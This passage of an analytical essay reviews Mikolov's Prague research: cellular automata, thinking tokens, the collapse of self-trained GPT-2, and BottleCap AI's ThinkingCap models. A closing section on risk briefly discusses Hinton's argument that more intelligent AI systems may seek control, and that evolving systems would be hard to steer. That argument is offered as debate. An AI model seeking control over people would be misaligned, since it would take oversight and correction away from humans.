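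On basic question answering, the best automaton scored 0.31. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, scored 0.20 with about the same number of adjustable weights. The transformer's final accuracy was higher, at 100% against the automaton's 81%, but it went through the training data ten times and the automaton only once. Another kind of reservoir, a fixed random network, learned about as fast as the automata, so the advantage seems to come from training very little rather than from anything special about cellular automata. The comparison also favours the automata somewhat, because Cisneros reported the best elementary rule for each task, and choosing that rule is a kind of learning.

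On these small tasks, reliable memory helped more than complex behaviour, and the group's complexity measures would not have selected the best rules. For repeating sequences, the best rules shifted cells sideways, which kept new inputs from overwriting earlier ones. For counting symbols, rule 37 did best, with an accuracy of about 81%, while most of the top ten stayed below 60%. Hudcová and Mikolov had placed rule 37 in the logarithmic group, among the orderly rules.

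### Foundation models as judges of what is interesting

Since 2024, other researchers have used foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, to judge what is interesting. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the internet to turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers. Their program uses CLIP to compare each frame of a simulation with earlier frames, and searches for simulations whose frames differ as much as possible from even their closest earlier match. They found cellular automata that they considered open-ended in the way the Game of Life is.

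Cisneros and colleagues in Prague gave high scores to systems whose local patterns persist, whereas Kumar and colleagues do almost the reverse and look for systems whose overall appearance keeps changing. Noise should score low on Kumar's measure too, because one patch of static looks much like another. Kumar and colleagues also rely more openly on human taste, since CLIP's measure of similarity comes from millions of pictures that people took and described. The Prague network learned only from the grid it was scoring, and people checked the results afterwards.

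Better automated evaluation has not yet produced endless novelty. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) added a second model that takes each simulation as input and generates the next target, starting from prompts such as "a caterpillar". They tested this in Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life. After eight rounds, the novelty score within a simulation had risen by an average of only 0.009 with one version of the method and 0.002 with the other, and the second gain was smaller than its margin of error. The average scores were about 0.05, so a typical final frame was still very similar to an earlier one.

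Another project used Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) had vision-language models make the choices instead. It concluded that longer and more varied runs would be needed to judge whether the models are capable of open-ended discovery.

### Whether anything evolved without end

None of the group's systems showed open-ended evolution. Cisneros found automata with lasting and sometimes self-copying structures, but he did not show that useful variations pass from one copy to the next. Hudcová and Mikolov measured how systems settle, and Herel and colleagues evolved agents for fixed tasks in fixed environments. Kruszewski and Mikolov's artificial chemistry came closest, but its self-reproducing structures died out.

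In an outside review, *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), Sayama and Nehaniv credited Cisneros's studies of automata with helping to revive interest in the subject, but noted that the studies did not deal with the evolution of self-reproducing patterns.

Sayama had already shown such evolution in a cellular automaton in 1999 with his evoloops, which are loops of cells that carry their own building instructions and copy them to their offspring. Collisions between loops alter the instructions, and the variants that reproduce faster take over, although the rules include no score for success. A researcher had to design the first loop and its rules carefully, whereas the Prague group hoped to find systems where self-copying and evolution would arise by themselves.

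Even evoloops do not keep growing more complex. They evolved towards the smallest possible size, although their genes kept changing long afterwards. Sayama and Nehaniv report that one or a few successful species eventually dominate in nearly all systems of this kind. Citing Cisneros's work, they suggest checking whether the behaviour of evolving patterns becomes steadily harder to compress. Such a test would need a way to rule out plain disorder, the same problem Cisneros and colleagues met in 2019.

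## Language models: the group's work and Mikolov's public views

When Mikolov returned to language models in Prague, he and Herel pursued two questions from the founding agenda: whether a model could use more computation on harder problems, and whether it could develop further by learning from its own output.

### Thinking tokens

A language model normally does about the same amount of computation for every word it predicts, whether the word is easy to predict, like the next one in a nursery rhyme, or hard, like the answer to "how much is 56 times 37". In *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling* (2024), which they had presented at a conference on AI and theorem proving in 2023, Herel and Mikolov pointed out that people cannot do such a calculation at once either.

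They proposed the thinking token, a special token with no meaning of its own that they insert after a word. When a recurrent network reads one, it updates its internal state once more before predicting the next real word. They hoped that a model would eventually decide when to use these tokens and how many to use. In 2016, Mikolov had co-written a paper on a related idea, recurrent networks that recompute only part of their internal state at a step.

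The experiment tested the simplest version, with the same number of thinking tokens after every word. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer, with a single layer of 450 units. Herel and Mikolov trained it on ordinary text and on text with the added tokens, then compared perplexities:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next

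A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Herel and Mikolov excluded the thinking tokens from the average to keep the comparison fair.

| Text | No thinking tokens | One per word | Two per word | Three per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (news) | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia) | 76.8 | 82.4 | 89.1 | 94.0 |
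| Economics textbook | 49.0 | 51.4 | 56.2 | 60.9 |
| Maths questions | 19.8 | 19.8 | 21.0 | 24.4 |

The thinking tokens did not lower average perplexity on any of the four texts, and adding more raised it. Herel and Mikolov suggested that a longer run of these tokens makes the network more likely to forget what came before. They said the goal was better "thinking", not lower perplexity, and pointed to individual sentences that had improved, especially ones involving numbers or reasoning.

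Their main example is a question about the remainder of 8922293 divided by 263, followed by the answer, 18. With thinking tokens, the perplexity of the whole sentence fell from 16.8 to 13.1. But the word-by-word probabilities in their appendix show that the gain came almost entirely from two places in the question. The probability of the word "remainder" rose from 6% to 39%, and the number 8922293, which no calculation could have predicted, became slightly more probable. The probability of the correct answer, however, fell from 2.02% to 1.92%.

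Herel and Mikolov reported that the perplexity of a sentence about deficits raising the interest rate fell from 20.5 to 18.5 with thinking tokens. However, the probabilities they list for the sentence's seven words have a smaller product with thinking tokens than without, which should mean a higher perplexity.

They also chose as examples the sentences where the two models differed most. Some sentences will improve by chance in any such comparison. The average for the maths questions stayed at 19.8, so other sentences must have got worse.

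### Why written reasoning worked better

Herel himself co-wrote a critique in November 2024. Vennam, Valente and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, compared thinking tokens with chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They trained a small transformer to multiply, and adapted Llama 3.2, a model with a billion weights, to school maths problems (GSM8K) and science questions (OpenBookQA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

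| Training | 2-digit multiplication | 3-digit multiplication | GSM8K | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 37.2 |
| Thinking tokens | 7.3 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 37.2 |
| Chain-of-thought | 91.9 | 66.3 | 18.7 | 42.0 |
| Both | 92.3 | 67.8 | 17.5 | 39.6 |

Vennam and colleagues blamed the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Because the same token appears in many contexts, training adjusts these numbers in conflicting directions, and the adjustments largely cancel out. In their measurements, the embedding hardly changed from its starting value. When they used two different thinking tokens, both embeddings clearly changed.

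They took this as confirmation but reported no accuracy for the version with two tokens, so it is unclear whether a cleaner training signal would have improved the answers. The comparison was also uneven because the chain-of-thought models saw the intermediate results during training and the others did not.

A simpler reason to expect written steps to work better than thinking tokens is that they record intermediate results. To multiply 56 by 37, a model can write that 56 × 30 is 1,680 and 56 × 7 is 392, then read both numbers back and add them to get 2,072. A thinking token is the same symbol every time, so it cannot record either number, and the network has to keep both in its internal state.

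The type of network also matters. In a recurrent network, each thinking token adds a sequential step to the computation. In a transformer, it mostly adds parallel calculations, and the number of layers still limits how many steps can run in sequence. Herel and Mikolov had recommended the method for recurrent networks in particular, so the 2024 test was not entirely fair to their idea. But their own results with a recurrent network were hardly better.

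Later reasoning models write out their steps. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that these models usually write more than conventional ones and so use more computation on each answer. Herel and Mikolov were right that hard questions need extra computation and that a model should be able to determine how much. But the method that worked was chain-of-thought, which had appeared in 2022, before their proposal.

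### Collapse of self-trained models

The second question, which was closer to evolution, was whether a model could "self-evolve" by learning from its own output, as people build on their earlier thoughts. Herel and Mikolov (2024) tested this in *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models*. They took GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and had it generate a passage. They then adjusted its weights to make that passage more probable, and repeated the process. After each update, they measured how well the model predicted human-written Wikipedia text. They planned to stop when the output became repetitive or after 1,000 rounds.

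GPT-2 got steadily worse at predicting human text, while its error on its own text fell almost to zero. In one run it started with a rambling but readable passage about entrepreneurs. After 50 rounds it was repeating a sentence about cannabis users, and after 100 it wrote repeatedly that the "final" release was the "right time". The run ended at round 133. The collapse came sooner with larger updates and, across versions with 100 million to 1.5 billion weights, with larger models. A test on Penn Treebank showed a similar pattern.

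Herel and Mikolov concluded that current architectures limit self-evolution and that entirely new models might do better. The experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion because nothing in the loop separated good passages from bad ones. In evolutionary terms, it had variation and inheritance but no selection, and a new architecture would have the same problem.

The sampling settings also made repetition more likely. Herel and Mikolov generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words more likely, and allowed only the 500 most probable tokens at each step. Each passage was therefore somewhat more predictable than text sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, and training on it made the next passage more predictable again.

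Models can learn from their own output when something outside them checks it. AlphaZero could learn from games against itself because the rules of chess determine who won. Reasoning models similarly learn from their own attempts at problems, which are checked against the correct answers. This supports evolution as a model for learning, provided that it includes selection.

Herel and Mikolov also warned that collapse could become a serious problem as generated text fills the web and developers train new models on it. Developers can filter that text and mix it with human writing, so their situation is much less extreme than training a model only on its own output. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026), which cites the Prague paper, studied the closed loop in GPT-2 and four other models of up to 2.8 billion weights. It found that surface markers become more common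 while deeper syntax disappears, so the damage is more selective than a general increase in repetition.

### BottleCap AI

Mikolov then started a company, BottleCap AI, with Jaroslav Beck, a co-founder of the studio behind the virtual reality game *Beat Saber*, and became its chief scientific officer. Herel, who had already set up an algorithmic trading venture with Mikolov, is the company's senior scientist and head of development. Seedtable's *BottleCap AI*, an entry in a database of start-ups, lists Herel as a third founder and 2024 as the founding year, but BottleCap AI said in a post dated 13 May 2025 that it had started one month earlier. The company's date is more reliable, although the founders may have begun working together earlier.

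Beck and Mikolov funded the company themselves at first. It then raised $7.5 million in a seed round led by the investment firm 20VC. The company says it aims to make the most prominent language models 100 times more efficient. In the May 2025 post, it reported an algorithm that cuts training costs by up to 50%. It later built its own model, CAP1, for a news app called Pulse.

The company's best-documented work is ThinkingCap, a series of other companies' models modified to produce shorter reasoning. The first, from the summer of 2026, is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The company measures the shortening in "thinking tokens", meaning the ordinary words and word pieces in a model's written reasoning, not the special token of 2023.

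The model card, BottleCap AI's *ThinkingCap Qwen3.6 27B*, advertises 50% less reasoning on average. On twelve benchmarks unrelated to the training data, the saving was 45.8%, while average accuracy slipped from 81.5% to 80.7%. On seven related to it, the saving was 57.7% and accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.4%. "Half the reasoning at similar accuracy" is therefore a fair summary of the first model, but the details vary a good deal:

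- On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, reasoning fell from 10,777 tokens to 3,351 and accuracy from 85.5% to 83.8%.
- On a competition in mathematics, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%, a difference within the margin of error.
- On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, accuracy rose from 80.7% to 84.3%. Part of the gain may have come from the limit on length, since the original model more often ran out of room before it gave an answer.
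- On a test of tasks that a model carries out as an agent, the saving was only 25.2%.

Accuracy fell on eight of the twelve unrelated benchmarks. Most of the drops were too small to mean much individually, but together they suggest a slight real loss. BottleCap also averaged the percentage saved on each question, which gives short and long answers equal weight. On the mathematics competition, this average was 38%, but the total amount of reasoning fell by only 30%, which matters more to a user who pays by the token.

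The later free models have saved less. The second saved 37% on average, and between 11% and 66% depending on the benchmark, according to Sedlák's *Tomáš Mikolov a Jaroslav Beck vydali druhý AI model*. The series had five models by October 2026. The two newest are based on Google's Gemma 4 and another version of Qwen. In *Mikolov a Beck vylepšili umělou inteligenci Googlu*, Sedlák put the average saving at almost 39% for their free versions and 60% or slightly more for their paid versions.

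The first model passed 300,000 downloads within days, Sedlák reported in *Český AI model od Mikolova a Becka má přes 300 tisíc stažení*. An outside developer, khudgins, reproduced the approach on a small coding model and, in *Ornith 1.0 9B ThinkingCap*, reported 74% shorter reasoning on maths prompts and a smaller reduction on code, with better accuracy. This supports BottleCap's results but also suggests that competitors could easily copy the method.

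ThinkingCap clearly departs from the founding agenda. The Prague group wanted systems that grow by themselves without anyone specifying the answers, whereas ThinkingCap makes a finished transformer more efficient by training it further on a curated set of problems. It fits Mikolov's earlier career much better, since word2vec and fastText also succeeded largely because they were simple and fast. The company is still far from a hundredfold gain, since a saving of 45.8% makes the reasoning about 1.85 times as efficient and a saving of 60% makes it 2.5 times as efficient.

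### Research culture and computing power

In 2023 Mikolov criticised AI researchers for following one another and chasing benchmark scores, and objected to the unequal distribution of computing power.

Mikolov's own career is good evidence against the complaint about benchmarks. They gave him, an outsider from Brno, a way to prove experts wrong, because a 50% cut in perplexity persuades people only if they can compare it with other models' results on the same text. Researchers still cite his doctoral thesis for a standard version of Penn Treebank. Benchmarks become harmful when a paper offers nothing but a higher score.

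Researchers' concentration on one approach has also produced better results than Mikolov acknowledged. Because so many people worked on transformers, improvements in hardware, software and data accumulated. The success of transformers doesn't show that the neglected alternatives were bad, since hardly anyone tried them on a comparable scale.

Mikolov's claims about computing power were his best supported. BottleCap says that training a leading model can cost tens of millions of dollars, several times its seed round. In November 2026 Novinky.cz's *Závod o nejvýkonnější AI přeje gigantům. Šanci dává menším firmám i čeština* reported that rising costs favour the largest technology companies, but smaller ones can still succeed with cheaper models for particular tasks or local languages. ThinkingCap follows a similar strategy, but it depends on Alibaba, Google and Nvidia continuing to give their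 models away.

BottleCap went further when it announced its funding, saying that adding computing power works until "costs explode, and true reasoning barely improves". GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 counts heavily against the claim about reasoning, though the runs were expensive, which fits the claim about costs. Better algorithms may also explain much of the progress, which would support BottleCap's case for the efficiency it sells.

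### Risk and regulation

Mikolov has long been relaxed about the dangers of AI. In 2018, while still at Facebook, he suggested that not building AI might be the greater danger. He has said in a podcast that AI is not a threat, and he criticised Geoffrey Hinton's warnings in a 2024 conversation with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

The 2018 argument has some force. If advanced AI could cure diseases or help prevent other disasters, people would die because of a delay. But those who want to go more slowly usually expect to get these benefits later, whereas nobody could undo a catastrophe that killed everyone or permanently took control away from people. The disagreement is about how likely such a catastrophe is and how much extra time would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny can reasonably want to hurry, but the benefits of AI are not evidence that the risk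 is tiny.

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about this risk. He argues that AI systems may become more intelligent than people, and that gaining more control could help a system achieve almost any goal. There are few examples of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent. A convincing answer would have to show that such systems are far off, that they won't seek control, or that people could stop them.

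The first of these answers came from doubts about how soon general intelligence will arrive, and it has become much weaker as models have learned to handle unfamiliar tasks. Mikolov's agenda makes the other two harder to defend, because a system that evolves without an objective would be difficult to predict or steer, as Cisneros acknowledged. If the Prague project had succeeded, Hinton's concern would have applied especially to it. Those of Mikolov's remarks that can be dated are from 2018 and 2024, so he may see the models of late 2026 differently.

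The clearest statement on regulation comes from Mikolov's company, BottleCap, which says that innovation in Europe "can move slower than it should due to heavy regulation". The company took its name from a meme that contrasts Europe's tethered bottle caps with SpaceX's rockets, a comparison it calls exaggerated.

The company gives no example of a rule that has held it back, and rules are unlikely to have held back its main product. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. ThinkingCap's light retraining almost certainly used far less than that.
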